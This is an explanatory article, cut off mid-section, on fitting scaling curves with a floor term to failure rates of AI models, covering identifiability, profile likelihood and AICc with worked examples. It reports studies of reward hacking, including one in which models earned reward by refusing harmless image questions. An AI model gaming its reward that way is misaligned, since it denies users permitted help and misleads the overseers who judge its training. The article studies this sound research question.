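# How far to trust claims, fitted to a handful of AI models, that a failure rate will persist at any scale

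## What it means to say that a failure rate has a floor

Studies of AI safety often give the same test to several AI models of increasing size and measure each model's failure rate, which is the share of test cases on which it errs, misbehaves or yields to an attack. In some of these studies, the rate drops steeply among the smaller models and then hardly changes among the larger ones, and the researchers conclude that making models bigger will not eliminate the failures. The floor is the level that the rate approaches as models grow without limit.

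In reward hacking, a model in training earns reward through behavior that its designers did not want. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained four models to decide whether to answer or refuse questions about images. The reward scored only the form of the output and strongly favored refusal, so a model could earn it by refusing harmless questions. A much larger model judged the outputs and found hacking in 42.6% of those from the model with 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), 33.2% at 4 billion, 19.1% at 8 billion and 18.3% at 32 billion. Yao and colleagues concluded that scaling reduces hacking but is not enough on its own. The last two rates are close enough to suggest a floor of about 18%, a level that no larger model of this kind would get below. Whether the four rates support that conclusion depends on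 the curve one draws through them.

### The curve and its three parameters

Scale means whatever resource the researchers increase from one model to the next. Usually this is the parameter count, sometimes the amount of training data or computation. A quantity follows a power law when multiplying the scale by some factor always multiplies the quantity by a fixed factor too: if a fourfold increase in size halves the rate once, it halves it every time. A pure power law heads towards zero. To let the rate settle somewhere above zero, researchers add a constant:

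y = c + a·N^(-b)

Here y is the failure rate, N is the scale and c is the floor. The excess over the floor is a·N^(-b), where a is its size at N = 1 and b sets how quickly it shrinks as N grows. The table compares a floor of 5% with no floor, using a = 30%, b = 0.5 and N in billions of parameters.

| N (billions) | Excess | Rate if c = 5% | Rate if c = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 35% | 30% |
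| 4 | 15% | 20% | 15% |
| 16 | 7.5% | 12.5% | 7.5% |
| 64 | 3.8% | 8.8% | 3.8% |
| 256 | 1.9% | 6.9% | 1.9% |
| 1,024 | 0.9% | 5.9% | 0.9% |

Doubling a would double the excess in every row. With b lowered to 0.25, halving the excess would take a sixteenfold increase in size instead of a fourfold one.

On ordinary axes, the last two columns have the same shape, with one five points above the other. Both fall steeply and then flatten, so flattening on an ordinary plot is not evidence of a floor. Logarithmic axes, on which equal distances represent equal ratios, show the difference. The column without a floor becomes a straight line because every step halves the rate. The column with a floor becomes a curve that levels out towards 5%, with the rate falling to 57% of its previous value in the first step but only to 86% in the last.

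*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) gives a real example. A safety probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations and flags, for example, harmful requests. Its usual score, AUROC, cannot exceed 1. Across seven models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the scores levelled off towards 1, which made progress appear to be running out. Wu and Wei plotted the gap between the score and 1 on logarithmic axes. The gap fell from 0.18 to 0.056 along a nearly straight line, shrinking by about 14% with each doubling of model size.

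Researchers usually choose a, b and c by least squares. For any trial values, the curve predicts a failure rate for each model, and the fitting program adjusts the values to make the sum of the squared differences between predicted and measured rates as small as it can. Many researchers take logarithms of the rates first, as *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision* (Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai, 2022) does, so that each difference is measured relative to the rate. This choice matters most for low rates. On the logarithmic scale, predicting 3% when the measured rate was 2% adds about 200 times as much to the sum as predicting 36% when it was 35%. Either way, the program returns a value for c, the fitted floor, even when very different values would fit the same points almost as well.

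### Four claims that share a word

Researchers who call a failure irreducible, or write that scale does not eliminate it, can mean quite different things.

In its weakest sense, a floor means that the largest model tested still failed sometimes. The 18.3% failure rate in the reward-hacking experiment is enough to establish this, as is the finding in *SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark of long programming tasks, that more capable models hack their rewards less but do not stop. Testing one model on enough cases can support this kind of claim, but we can't infer the next model's failure rate from it.

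A stronger claim is that improvement is slowing. Showing this takes at least three models, and "slowing" is ambiguous. In the table's last column, the gain per step shrinks from 15 percentage points to one, but the rate still halves every time. Slowing is evidence of a floor only when the proportional gains shrink too. In the figures from Yao and colleagues, the doubling from 2 to 4 billion parameters cut hacking by 22%, the next doubling cut it by 42%, and the two doublings from 8 to 32 billion together cut it by 4%. The proportional gains did shrink there, but the evidence for this rests on the last two models alone, and the decline was speeding up before them.

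A still stronger claim is that the rate has a positive limit under this data, this training method and this test. This is a conditional floor, meaning that it holds while something else stays fixed. Conditional floors are common and can be real. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, trained speech recognizers on growing amounts of audio. A model with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at around 170 hours, and one with 6 million at around 860 hours, while a model with 87 million kept close to the overall trend for longer. Anyone who had studied only the smallest model would have found a real plateau, but could have mistaken it for a limit on speech recognition in general. Wu and Wei use the word "floor" in this conditional sense. With enough labeled examples, the probe on each model levels off at a floor, which is lower for larger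 models.

A bend in the curve is not enough to support a conditional floor. The measurements also have to rule out curves with c = 0, and there has to be some reason to expect the same curve to continue past the largest model measured. The second requirement matters because a new data distribution or training protocol can change both the floor and the slope, as Zhao and Ren (2026) note in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*.

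The strongest version of the claim is that no system could do better. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) come close to making it in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained image classifiers to withstand tiny deliberate alterations to pictures, fitted curves to many training runs, and predicted that accuracy under attack would level off near 90%. They concluded that "perfect robustness is impossible". But the limit in their fitted curve depends on the quality of the training images. They also attribute the remaining 10% error largely to altered pictures that no longer match their labels, which people get wrong too, so they ask for a better-designed attack. Even this limit therefore applies to a particular test.

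The strongest claim, that a failure rate will persist at any scale, covers systems nobody has built, so more measurements of the same kind cannot establish it. It needs an argument based on the task itself. Such an argument exists for one quantity in machine learning, and the usual interpretation of the fitted constant comes from that quantity.

### From the entropy of text to a failure rate

Researchers were fitting this constant before large language models existed. In *Learning Curves*, Cortes, Jackel and colleagues fitted the test error of classifiers, including networks that read handwritten digits, as a constant plus a power law in the number of training examples. Error on the training examples rises towards the same limit that test error falls towards, so they could estimate the constant from both sides, which safety studies usually cannot do. With three sizes of training set, they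 predicted one network's error on the full database well. They also found that adjusting a constraint on the classifier's weights changed the limit, which makes it a conditional floor.

In language modeling, the constant came to represent the entropy of the text. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one), and its loss measures how little probability it gave to the tokens that actually came next. The next word is nearly certain after "the capital of France is", but many words could follow "she opened the", and even a perfect model has to spread its probability over them. The entropy is the average uncertainty that remains for such a model. The loss equals this entropy plus a term for the mismatch between the model's probabilities and the true ones, and because that term cannot be negative, no model can get below the entropy. *Deriving Neural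 Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) describes the entropy as belonging strictly to the data.

Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, called the constant in the fitted curve the irreducible loss and the power-law term the reducible loss. They interpreted the constant as an estimate of the entropy of the data, on the stated assumption that a model given unlimited data and then unlimited size could match the data exactly. If the constant is a property of the data, it should come out the same whether one scales up parameters or computation. The two fits gave 3.12 and 3.13 for images of 8 by 8 pixels, but 0.28 and 0.14 for mathematics problems. Henighan and colleagues thought a detail of the training method might explain the latter discrepancy.

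For text itself they could not obtain a meaningful estimate at all. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) had used a pure power law, with no constant, and Schram, Hiller and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning*, still do, over a limited range of computation. Such a curve must fail eventually, since it runs to zero and the entropy does not. A value for text came with Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained over 400 models and fitted

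L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the loss, D the number of training tokens and E the constant, which came out at 1.69. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) carries the same form and the same interpretation over to another type of language model. The equation also shows how a conditional floor arises. Suppose someone enlarges the model but keeps to 300 billion training tokens, as many developers did at the time. The loss then approaches E + B/D^β, which by Hoffmann and colleagues' constants is about 1.94. A study that varied only model size would report that number as the limit, although 0.25 of it would disappear with more data.

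Researchers who apply the constant to a failure rate use the same equation, but the argument that justified it no longer applies. The nearest counterpart to entropy is Bayes error, the share of cases that even the best possible classifier gets wrong because the input does not determine the answer. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues built an artificial task with such a limit by flipping each label with a probability of 20%, so that no classifier could average fewer than 20% errors. Nobody has an equivalent figure for most safety tests. Whether a model should help with a plainly harmful request is not random, and a model that always declines has a failure rate of zero on a test of such requests. Where errors do have a lower bound, it may have more than one source. Hestness and colleagues included both Bayes error and mislabeled examples in their "irreducible error region", and reported that none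 of the real applications they studied had reached it.

The floor curve can also rise above 1, which a failure rate cannot do. With the table's values and a 5% floor, it gives a model of 50 million parameters a failure rate of 139%. Very small models actually fail about as often as random guessing would, and the power law applies only to larger ones. *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) therefore adds a transition from the guessing level to the falling part of the curve. Without this transition, results from models that are still guessing can distort the estimate of the floor.

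A good fit does not show that a floor exists either. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. A large enough one can reconstruct perfectly, so its error should have no floor. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) predicts no floor, but reports that the curve fitted substantially worse without a constant term, for reasons it describes as not fully understood. It suggests that part of the input has little structure and that reconstruction of this part improves extremely slowly. In a trial on pure noise, the exponent was 0.04, which means that making the autoencoder ten times larger removes only 9% of the error. Over the sizes anyone can afford to train, such a slow decline looks much like a floor.

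A floor in the loss does not imply a floor in the errors people care about. When Henighan and colleagues adapted their image generators to classify photographs, the classification error kept falling as the models grew, even where the generators' loss had nearly levelled off.

### What depends on the answer

Suppose that a developer can tolerate a failure rate of 1%. If the rate has a floor at 5%, no amount of scale will bring it down to 1%, and the developer must instead change the training, filter inputs and outputs, add human review, or decide not to use the model for that purpose. If the rate is falling without a floor, scale can provide part of the reduction, and the question is how much scale is needed. Zhao and Ren show that halving the excess requires multiplying the scale by 2^(1/b). That is a factor of 4 when b is 0.5 and about 23 when b is 0.22, the value Wu and Wei found for their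 probes. When b is 0.05, the factor is roughly a million, so a developer planning the next few models needs the other safeguards as much as if the rate had a floor.

A conditional floor calls instead for changing whatever the study held fixed. Yao and colleagues did this by giving the same models a reward that also compared the answer with a reference. At 32 billion parameters, the hacking rate was 11.9% under the new reward and 18.3% under the original. Changing the reward therefore lowered the rate by 6.4 percentage points, while growing from 8 to 32 billion parameters under the original reward had lowered it by 0.8. That comparison supports work on rewards whether or not the original curve has a floor.

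## Why a few models cannot pin down the limit of a curve

To see how different floors can fit the same points, suppose that a researcher tests five models, with 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 billion parameters, and compares two curves, with N in billions:

y = 30%·N^(-0.2)

y = 5% + 25%·N^(-0.27)

The first curve falls towards zero as N grows, and the second falls towards 5%. Over the tested range they are nearly the same.

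| N (billions) | No floor | Floor of 5% | Gap (points) | Sampling error with 1,000 prompts (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 30.0% | 0.0 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 24.1% | 23.6% | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 18.9% | 18.4% | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| 30 | 15.2% | 15.0% | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 11.9% | 12.2% | 0.3 | 1.0 |

The last column is the standard error, √(y(1−y)/n), where n is the number of prompts. If the researcher repeated a test with fresh prompts, about a third of the results would differ from the model's true rate by more than this. The curves never differ by more than half a percentage point, and where they differ most, the standard error is more than twice the gap between them.

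The two curves separate only outside the measured range. The first predicts a failure rate of 7.5% at 1 trillion parameters and 3.0% at 100 trillion, while the second predicts 8.9% and 6.1%. If the first curve is right, a developer who needs a failure rate of 4% could reach it with a model of about 24 trillion parameters, but if the second is right, no model would be large enough.

### Two reasons a parameter can stay unknown

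Statisticians call a parameter identifiable when the data confine it to a usefully narrow range. Some parameters are not identifiable because no data of the kind collected could determine them. For example, Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the curve L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β to language models. If every model trains on the same number of tokens D, the data determine the sum E + B/D^β but not E itself. Even a thousand such models, measured without error, would leave E unknown unless D varied.

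The floor in y = c + a·N^(-b) is different, because exact measurements would determine it. Take three models whose sizes grow by a constant factor, such as 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters, and call their failure rates y₁, y₂ and y₃. Some algebra then gives

c = (y₁·y₃ − y₂²) / (y₁ + y₃ − 2y₂)

On the second curve above, the three rates are 30%, 18.4% and 12.2%, and the formula returns the correct floor, c = 5%. If sampling error raises the middle rate by 1.2 points, to 19.6%, the formula returns −6%. If it lowers the middle rate by the same amount, to 17.2%, the formula returns 9%. The numerator and denominator are both small differences between much larger quantities, so a small error in one rate becomes a large error in c. The floor is identifiable in principle but not from these data, and better data would help.

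The reward-hacking rates that Yao and colleagues measured show the same sensitivity. The formula gives a floor of 18.3% when applied to the rates for their models with 2, 8 and 32 billion parameters, but 61% when applied to those for the models with 2, 4 and 8 billion, where the decline was speeding up. The second floor is higher than any rate they measured.

### How the floor trades off against the exponent

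The two curves in the first table agree so closely because a higher floor can make up for a larger exponent. On logarithmic axes, the steepness of the floor curve at failure rate y is

b·(1 − c/y)

The steepness of a curve is the percentage by which the failure rate falls when scale grows by 1%. For the curve without a floor, it is 0.2 everywhere. For the curve with a 5% floor, it is 0.27·(1 − 5/18.4), or 0.197, at 10 billion parameters. The measurements determine the steepness fairly well, but they cannot determine the exponent b and the floor c separately, because raising both together leaves the steepness almost unchanged.

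The two curves differ in how their steepness changes with model size. With the 5% floor, the steepness declines from 0.225 at 1 billion parameters to 0.159 at 100 billion. To detect that decline, a researcher has to estimate one slope from the small models and another from the large ones, then compare them. With five models, each slope is estimated from two or three points.

Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, found the same trade-off in measurements of language-model loss. They fitted a power law in model size, with and without a constant, to six models from Pythia, a family of open language models all trained on 300 billion tokens. Including the constant nearly doubled the exponent and cut the mean squared error almost tenfold. The entropy of text keeps the loss above zero, which is an independent reason to include the constant, and a fit without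 it badly underestimates how fast the rest of the loss shrinks.

Researchers usually have no such reason to add a constant when they fit a failure rate. If the true floor is zero and they add the constant anyway, noise or a slight bend in the data can produce a positive fitted floor and an exponent that is too large. An extra parameter always improves the fit somewhat, and with six points it can improve it a great deal, so researchers use criteria such as AICc that penalize each parameter.

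### Drawing and reading a profile likelihood

The likelihood of a curve is the probability of obtaining the measured results if that curve were true. A profile likelihood shows the highest likelihood attainable for each possible floor, c. To draw one, the researcher fixes c, has the program find the a and b that fit best, records the likelihood, and repeats this for other values of c.

Suppose the five models fail on 300, 238, 187, 151 and 121 of 1,000 prompts. These counts lie between the two curves in the first table. To score a fit, we divide the difference between each measured and predicted rate by the sampling error, square the result and add up the five squares. We call this total the misfit, and a lower misfit means a higher likelihood.

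| Floor held at | Best a | Best b | Misfit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 29.8% | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| 3% | 27.0% | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| 5% | 25.1% | 0.27 | 0.06 |
| 8% | 22.4% | 0.34 | 0.6 |
| 10% | 20.6% | 0.41 | 1.7 |
| 12% | 18.7% | 0.51 | 4.2 |

As the floor c rises down the table, the exponent more than doubles to compensate. The misfit is almost flat for floors from 0 to 5%, so these counts do not identify the floor. If they did, the misfit would rise steeply on both sides of a narrow minimum. The lowest misfit is close to zero only because the invented counts lie so near the curves. Real measurements would scatter more, so the fits should be compared by how far the misfit rises above its minimum.

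By the usual rule, the 95% interval contains every floor whose misfit is within 3.84 of the lowest. Here it runs from 0 to about 11.8%. The largest model failed on 12.1% of prompts, which already rules out any higher floor, because a falling curve never drops below its floor. Fitting a curve to all five models lowers that upper limit only slightly, from 12.1% to about 11.8%.

Most fitting programs print the best value of the floor and its standard error instead of drawing this profile. For these counts, they would print 3% with a standard error of about 9 points. Going two standard errors either side gives an interval from −15% to 21%, which includes negative failure rates and floors well above the largest model's failure rate. The profile avoids both because it refits the curve at each candidate floor.

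If the interval includes zero, the measurements are compatible with a curve that has no floor. That isn't evidence that the floor is zero, since the same interval also contains 5% and 10%. An interval that excludes zero is evidence for a floor, if the true curve has the assumed form. The cutoff of 3.84 is only approximate at zero, because a failure rate can't have a negative floor. The approximation matters when the misfit at zero is close to the cutoff, and in this example it is far from it.

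### What it would take to tell the two curves apart

Suppose the curve with the 5% floor is the true one. With 1,000 prompts per model, the expected misfit of the best curve without a floor is only about 0.28 higher than that of the true curve. This difference grows in proportion to the number of prompts, so the researcher would need roughly 13,500 prompts per model for an even chance of excluding a floor of zero, and about 28,000 for an 80% chance.

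Testing a larger model helps more than adding prompts. A sixth model with 1 trillion parameters, tested on 1,000 prompts, would raise the difference from 0.28 to about 1.6. Achieving the same gain with the original five models would take more than five times as many prompts. With all six models, about 2,400 prompts each would give an even chance of excluding zero.

These figures optimistically assume that sampling error is the only noise. Two models of the same size can differ because training started from different random values or saw the data in a different order. Developers also change their training methods between sizes, so the models in a family may not lie on a single curve. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, treat a fitted curve as valid only for one architecture, one distribution of training data and one training recipe.

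Extra prompts cannot remove this kind of scatter. If it typically moves each model's true rate one point above or below the curve, even unlimited prompts for the five models would leave an expected difference of about 0.4, far short of the 3.84 needed to exclude zero. For a fit to those five models to have an even chance of excluding zero, the scatter would have to be below about a third of a point. Researchers can estimate the scatter by training several models of the same size, but few safety studies have the budget to do so.

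### When the assumed equation is wrong

A profile likelihood shows which floors are consistent with the data if the equation is correct. *A Differential Theory of Quality–Resource Trade-offs for AI Model Selection* (Ignatov, 2026) examines what can be inferred about the floor under weaker assumptions. If we assume only that error never rises with scale, even perfect measurements allow any floor between zero and the lowest observed error, because nothing limits how far the curve falls beyond the largest model.

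A stronger assumption is that progress slows, the slowing itself slows, and so on at every level. Under this assumption, the floor could be anywhere from zero up to the value given by the three-point formula. Even exact measurements over a limited range could not determine the floor. Medical statisticians had the same problem when they tried to estimate the share of patients a treatment permanently cures.

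Ignatov then simulated how a floor can appear where none exists. The simulated error followed

y = exp(−[α(x − x₀)]^β)

where x is the logarithm of scale, y is the error as a share of the error from guessing, α sets the speed of improvement and x₀ is the point at which improvement starts. The shape index β lies between 0 and 1. At 1 the curve is an exact power law, a straight line on logarithmic axes. At lower values the line bends and the proportional gains keep shrinking, but the error still falls all the way to zero.

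Each simulated series had 11 points over a 164-fold range of scale, with noise of about 2%. Ignatov fitted the usual floor curve to each series and computed the floor share, the fitted floor divided by the lowest observed error. If the lowest observed error is 10% and the floor share is 0.96, the fitted floor is 9.6%.

| Shape index β | True floor | Fitted floor share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.98 |
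| 0.10 | 0 | 0.96 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.53 |
| 0.60 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 0.01 |

When the true curve was close to a power law, the fit was nearly right. The more the curve bent, the higher the fitted floor, because the fitted equation can represent a bend only through its floor. More data did not fix this, because extra measurements reduce noise and this error comes from fitting the wrong equation. With 22 points over a roughly 3,000-fold range, the floor share at a shape index of 0.6 was 0.52, slightly worse than with 11 points.

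Ignatov also fitted the floor curve to 117 published series from fields including image recognition, materials science and medicine, with a median of 11 models in each. The median floor share was 0.96. In the simulation, a curve with no floor and a shape index of 0.10 produces the same share. So a steadily bending curve without a floor can produce a fitted floor just below the best observed error, which looks like strong evidence that progress has run out. The published series may still have floors, and they constrain the shape index too weakly to show that it is about 0.10.

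It is hard to choose between equations by how well they predict. Ignatov took each series, removed one model at a time from between the smallest and the largest, fitted each curve to the rest and predicted the missing model's error. The median prediction error was 2.60% for the usual floor curve and 2.57% for a rival equation from survival analysis. Both curves have floors, so their near tie is not evidence for or against a floor.

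A power law without a floor did worse in the same test, with a median error of 4.4%, which is good evidence that many of the series bend on logarithmic axes. But a curve can bend without a floor, as the simulated one does. On the 36 series long enough for fits to 16 models, that kind of curve beat the usual floor curve by 43%.

If a fitted floor measured a property of the task, it should be the same whichever resource is on the horizontal axis. For ImageNet, a standard image classification test, Ignatov fitted one curve against parameter count and two against latency, the time a model takes to process its input. The three fitted floors ranged from 8.5% to 12.4%, and no single value lay inside all three 90% intervals. At most one of these floors can be the limit that the task imposes. They are also 1.4 to 2.1 times the estimated share of mislabeled images, so faulty labels alone do not account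 for them.

### Equally good fits, different predictions

Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, measured how much this ambiguity affects predictions. The standard fitting procedure starts from a grid of initial guesses, improves each one step by step, and returns the best result. They applied this procedure to four published sets of 81 to 149 language-model training runs, then searched for other parameter values that fitted at least as well.

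They extrapolated these alternative curves to 300 times the largest amount of computation in each set. The curves' estimates of the computation needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 in one set and 146 in another. Part of this difference arose because the standard procedure had not found the best fit. Its fitting error was 2% to 180% above the minimum, so many other curves could fit equally well or better.

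A synthetic example removes that complication. Mlodozeniec and Frei generated ten points with 2% noise from a curve that has no floor. It consists of two power laws joined end to end, with an exponent of 0.47 at smaller scales and 0.33 at larger ones. They then fitted the standard floor curve with a method that divides the space of possible parameters into boxes, calculates how good a fit each box could contain, and discards the boxes that cannot contain the best one. Unlike the standard procedure, this method is guaranteed to find the best fit in the region searched.

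At 300 times the tested range, two fits within 1% of the optimum differed by a factor of 74.6 in the computation they implied was needed to reach a given loss. All such fits predicted a loss between 0.12 and 0.24, more than twice the true value of about 0.045. They were too high because the decline had slowed from one power law to another, and a curve with a floor could only represent that slowing by starting to level off.

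A tolerance of 1% is also much stricter than statistical practice. For a least-squares fit to ten points with an unknown noise level, the usual 95% rule accepts any curve whose squared error is up to about 47% above the minimum. The range of predictions under that rule would therefore be wider than the one in this example, and would still not account for the possibility that the equation is wrong.

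Mlodozeniec and Frei's method and the profile likelihood both keep every curve that fits about equally well. The profile likelihood gives the range of floors among those curves, while Mlodozeniec and Frei's method gives the range of predictions at a chosen scale. The range of predictions is often more useful to a developer planning the next model, because curves with very different floors may still give similar predictions for a model only three times larger.

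### Missing a floor that exists

A fit can also put the limit too low. Uslu, Nachman and Ré (2026), in *Predict before you train*, trained networks to classify jets, the sprays of particles that come out of high-energy collisions, into 210 classes. Even a perfect classifier could not always tell these classes apart, so the loss cannot fall to zero. But when Uslu and colleagues fitted the same kind of equation as Hoffmann and colleagues to 136 combinations of model size and computation, the fitted limit was 10^-12, the lowest value the search allowed.

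When Uslu and colleagues refitted the curve with other measures of error, or to random subsets of the points, the estimated floor ranged from 0 to about 0.2, while the quality of the fit barely changed. The exponent for the amount of training data rose or fell to compensate, just as b does in the five-model example. They therefore reported only that the floor is at most about 0.2. Their largest model had a loss of 0.758, so the floor could be anywhere from zero to about a quarter of that loss.

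The same fit predicted the loss of each of five larger models to within 1%, though these models used up to 113 times as much computation as any model in the fit. The predictions could be this accurate without determining the floor because the losses were still far above all the possible floors, and in that range curves with different floors give nearly the same predictions.

The estimate of the best-known floor in language modeling has also changed. Hoffmann and colleagues, whose study is usually called Chinchilla after the model they built, had estimated this floor, the constant E, at 1.69. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from a published figure and repeated the fit. They found that the original optimizer had stopped too early because the program averaged the errors over the training runs instead of summing them. Averaging made further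 improvements too small for the optimizer to continue, so the parameters stayed close to their starting values.

This also made the reported uncertainty far too small. The original interval for the exponent that governs how model size should grow with computation ran from 0.454 to 0.455. An interval that narrow would have required hundreds of thousands of training runs, and Hoffmann and colleagues had a little over 400. The corrected interval was about 50 times wider. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) describes a new reading of the same figure, which also gave an interval more than 40 times wider than the original.

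When Barkeshli and colleagues refitted the reconstructed data without five outlying runs, E, the estimated loss that would remain with unlimited model size and data, rose by 0.13 to 1.82. The corresponding limit for models trained on 300 billion tokens, E + B/D^β, hardly changed, going from 1.94 to 1.95. The two fits therefore give similar limits for amounts of data that developers had actually used, but different limits for unlimited data.

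## What AICc can and cannot decide with five to ten models

To decide whether a failure rate has a floor, researchers often fit a power law with and without the constant c. Adding the constant can never make the fit worse, so they compare the two curves using an information criterion, which adds a penalty for each fitted parameter to a measure of misfit. They choose the curve with the lower total. For small samples, they usually use AICc, the Akaike information criterion with a small-sample correction.

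### Where the penalty comes from

The statistician Hirotugu Akaike developed the original criterion, AIC. Burnham and Anderson (2004), in *Multimodel Inference*, explain it as an estimate of the information lost when a fitted curve is used in place of the process that produced the data. Researchers can't calculate the whole loss, because part of it depends on the unknown process. But that part is the same for every curve, so they can estimate how much more information one curve loses than another.

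Suppose a researcher tests n models, knows that noise typically moves each result by σ, and fits a curve with k parameters. The residual sum of squares, RSS, adds up the squared gaps between measured and fitted values, and RSS/σ² is the misfit used in the profile likelihood. If the curve has the right shape, the misfit averages n − k. It falls short of n because each parameter lets the curve follow some of the noise. If the researcher tested the same models again and kept the old curve, the misfit would average n + k, because the curve would still be following the old noise. The original misfit therefore makes the curve look better than it is by 2k on average, and AIC adds that amount back:

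AIC = RSS/σ² + 2k

*Information criteria for deciding between normal regression models* (Maier, 2013) shows that the 2k term is exact for curves that are linear in their parameters, even if they have the wrong shape.

Researchers usually don't know σ, so they estimate σ² as RSS/n. The measure of misfit then becomes n·ln(RSS/n), and the noise variance counts as one more fitted parameter, so K = k + 1. A power law has K = 3 (a, b and the variance), and a power law with a floor has K = 4.

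Estimating the variance introduces a further bias. RSS/n is too small on average, and with few points it is sometimes close to zero, in which case fresh measurements look wildly improbable under the fitted curve. According to *Information Criterion for the Gaussian and/or Laplace Distribution Models* (2025), the inverse of the estimated variance averages n/(n − k − 2) times the inverse of the true one. Multiplying this by the n + k from above gives the average misfit on fresh data, and subtracting the original misfit, which is now exactly n, gives the penalty:

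n(n + k)/(n − k − 2) − n = 2K + 2K(K + 1)/(n − K − 1)

The 2K is Akaike's penalty and the rest is the small-sample correction. The full criterion is

AICc = n·ln(RSS/n) + 2K + 2K(K + 1)/(n − K − 1)

Nariaki Sugiura derived the AICc correction for linear regression in 1978. Hurvich and Tsai (1989) extended it to nonlinear regression and time series, and recommended it when the sample is small or the number of parameters is a sizable fraction of the number of observations. Burnham and Anderson recommend it whenever there are fewer than about 40 observations per parameter. A floor curve has four parameters, so the threshold is about 160 models, and practically every study of this kind has fewer.

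In this derivation, "fresh data" means new measurements of models at the same sizes, so AICc estimates how well a curve would predict a repeat of the experiment. A claim about a floor depends on how well the curve would predict a model a thousand times larger, which AICc does not estimate.

### How much better the floor curve has to fit

The floor curve wins if its improvement in fit outweighs its larger penalty. With seven models, the penalty is 6 + 24/3 = 14 for the power law and 8 + 40/2 = 28 for the floor curve. The floor curve therefore wins if

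7·ln(RSS without floor / RSS with floor) > 28 − 14 = 14

so its RSS has to be smaller by a factor of more than e², or 7.4. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of models.

| Models (n) | Penalty without floor | Penalty with floor | Times smaller the RSS must be | Chance of a false floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30 | undefined | – | – |
| 6 | 18 | 48 | 148 | 0.01% |
| 7 | 14 | 28 | 7.4 | 0.4% |
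| 8 | 12 | 21.3 | 3.2 | 1.0% |
| 10 | 10 | 16 | 1.8 | 2.4% |
| 20 | 7.5 | 10.7 | 1.17 | 5% |

The last column is the chance that noise alone gives a curve with a positive floor the better score when the true curve is a power law without one. The calculation treats the curves as linear in their parameters, which is only roughly true. With plain AIC the chance would be 18% for six models and 10% for twenty, so the correction is useful. But the strictness of the comparison depends heavily on n. Adding a seventh model to a study of six makes a false floor about 30 times more likely.

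With six models, AICc gives the floor curve the better score only if its typical miss is about 12 times smaller than the power law's (12 is roughly the square root of 148). If the power law typically misses by one percentage point, the floor curve must typically come within about 0.08 points of the measured rates. Even the true curve would rarely come that close, because a test with 1,000 prompts has a sampling error of more than a point at most of the failure rates in the earlier examples.

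In the earlier example with a true floor of 5%, this makes the floor much harder to detect. With six models, the largest at 1 trillion parameters, about 2,400 prompts per model gave an even chance of excluding zero by profile likelihood. For AICc to have an even chance of selecting the curve with a floor, the researcher would need more than 200,000 prompts per model, and every model would have to lie exactly on the curve. Most of this difference arises because AICc has to estimate the noise from the scatter of six points around the curve, while the profile likelihood used the known sampling error.

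In a study of six models, AICc will select a power law without a floor in almost any case, so that selection is not evidence that the floor is zero. It does support leaving the floor out when there are so few points, because a researcher who estimates one will probably predict a repeat of the experiment less accurately.

With five models, the AICc formula divides by zero for the floor curve, because n − K − 1 is zero. The average that the formula was meant to estimate is also infinite, because a curve with three adjustable parameters passes almost exactly through five points often enough to make it infinite. With four models, the correction for the floor curve is −40, so a program that applies the formula without checking the sample size would give the floor curve an excellent but meaningless score. AICc therefore cannot assess the four reward-hacking rates of Yao and colleagues.

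### A limit that exists and a curve that lacks one

AICc can also select a curve without a limit when a limit certainly exists. In *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models*, Feng and Frank (2026) trained small language models on transcripts of speech recorded in children's homes, using eight dataset sizes from 25,000 to 3.2 million words. They fitted the floor curve to the loss on unseen text. For the smaller of their two models, with 13.9 million parameters, AICc was 71.9 for the floor curve and 58.5 for a log-linear curve, in which the loss falls by a fixed amount each time the data double.

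The AICc difference of 13.4 is large. The penalty for the extra parameter accounts for 9.3 of it if Feng and Frank counted the noise variance in K, and for 5.6 if they did not, so the log-linear curve also fitted better before any penalty. That curve still cannot be right at every scale, because a loss that falls by a fixed amount with each tenfold increase in size eventually becomes negative, while the entropy of the text keeps the true loss above zero. The comparison shows that the log-linear curve described those eight sizes better, but it is not evidence of where the loss ends up.

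Before looking at the results, Feng and Frank set five requirements for an adequate fit. One was a better AICc than the log-linear curve's. The others concerned the precision of the exponent, the pattern of the residuals, the prediction of left-out sizes and the agreement between different samples of the data. None of their main fits met all five. They rightly concluded only that the standard curve did not summarize these data well, and noted that this does not exclude power laws under other training setups or fitting procedures.

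### A floor that won and then was not needed

For *Broken neural scaling laws in materials science* (2026), Großmann, Grunert and Runge trained neural networks to predict how metals respond to light from the arrangement of their atoms. They built three designs, each in seven sizes from about 100,000 to 100 million parameters, and trained them all on the same 20,000 materials. For each design they compared four curves: a power law, a power law with a floor, and two versions of a "broken" power law, whose exponent changes smoothly from one value to another.

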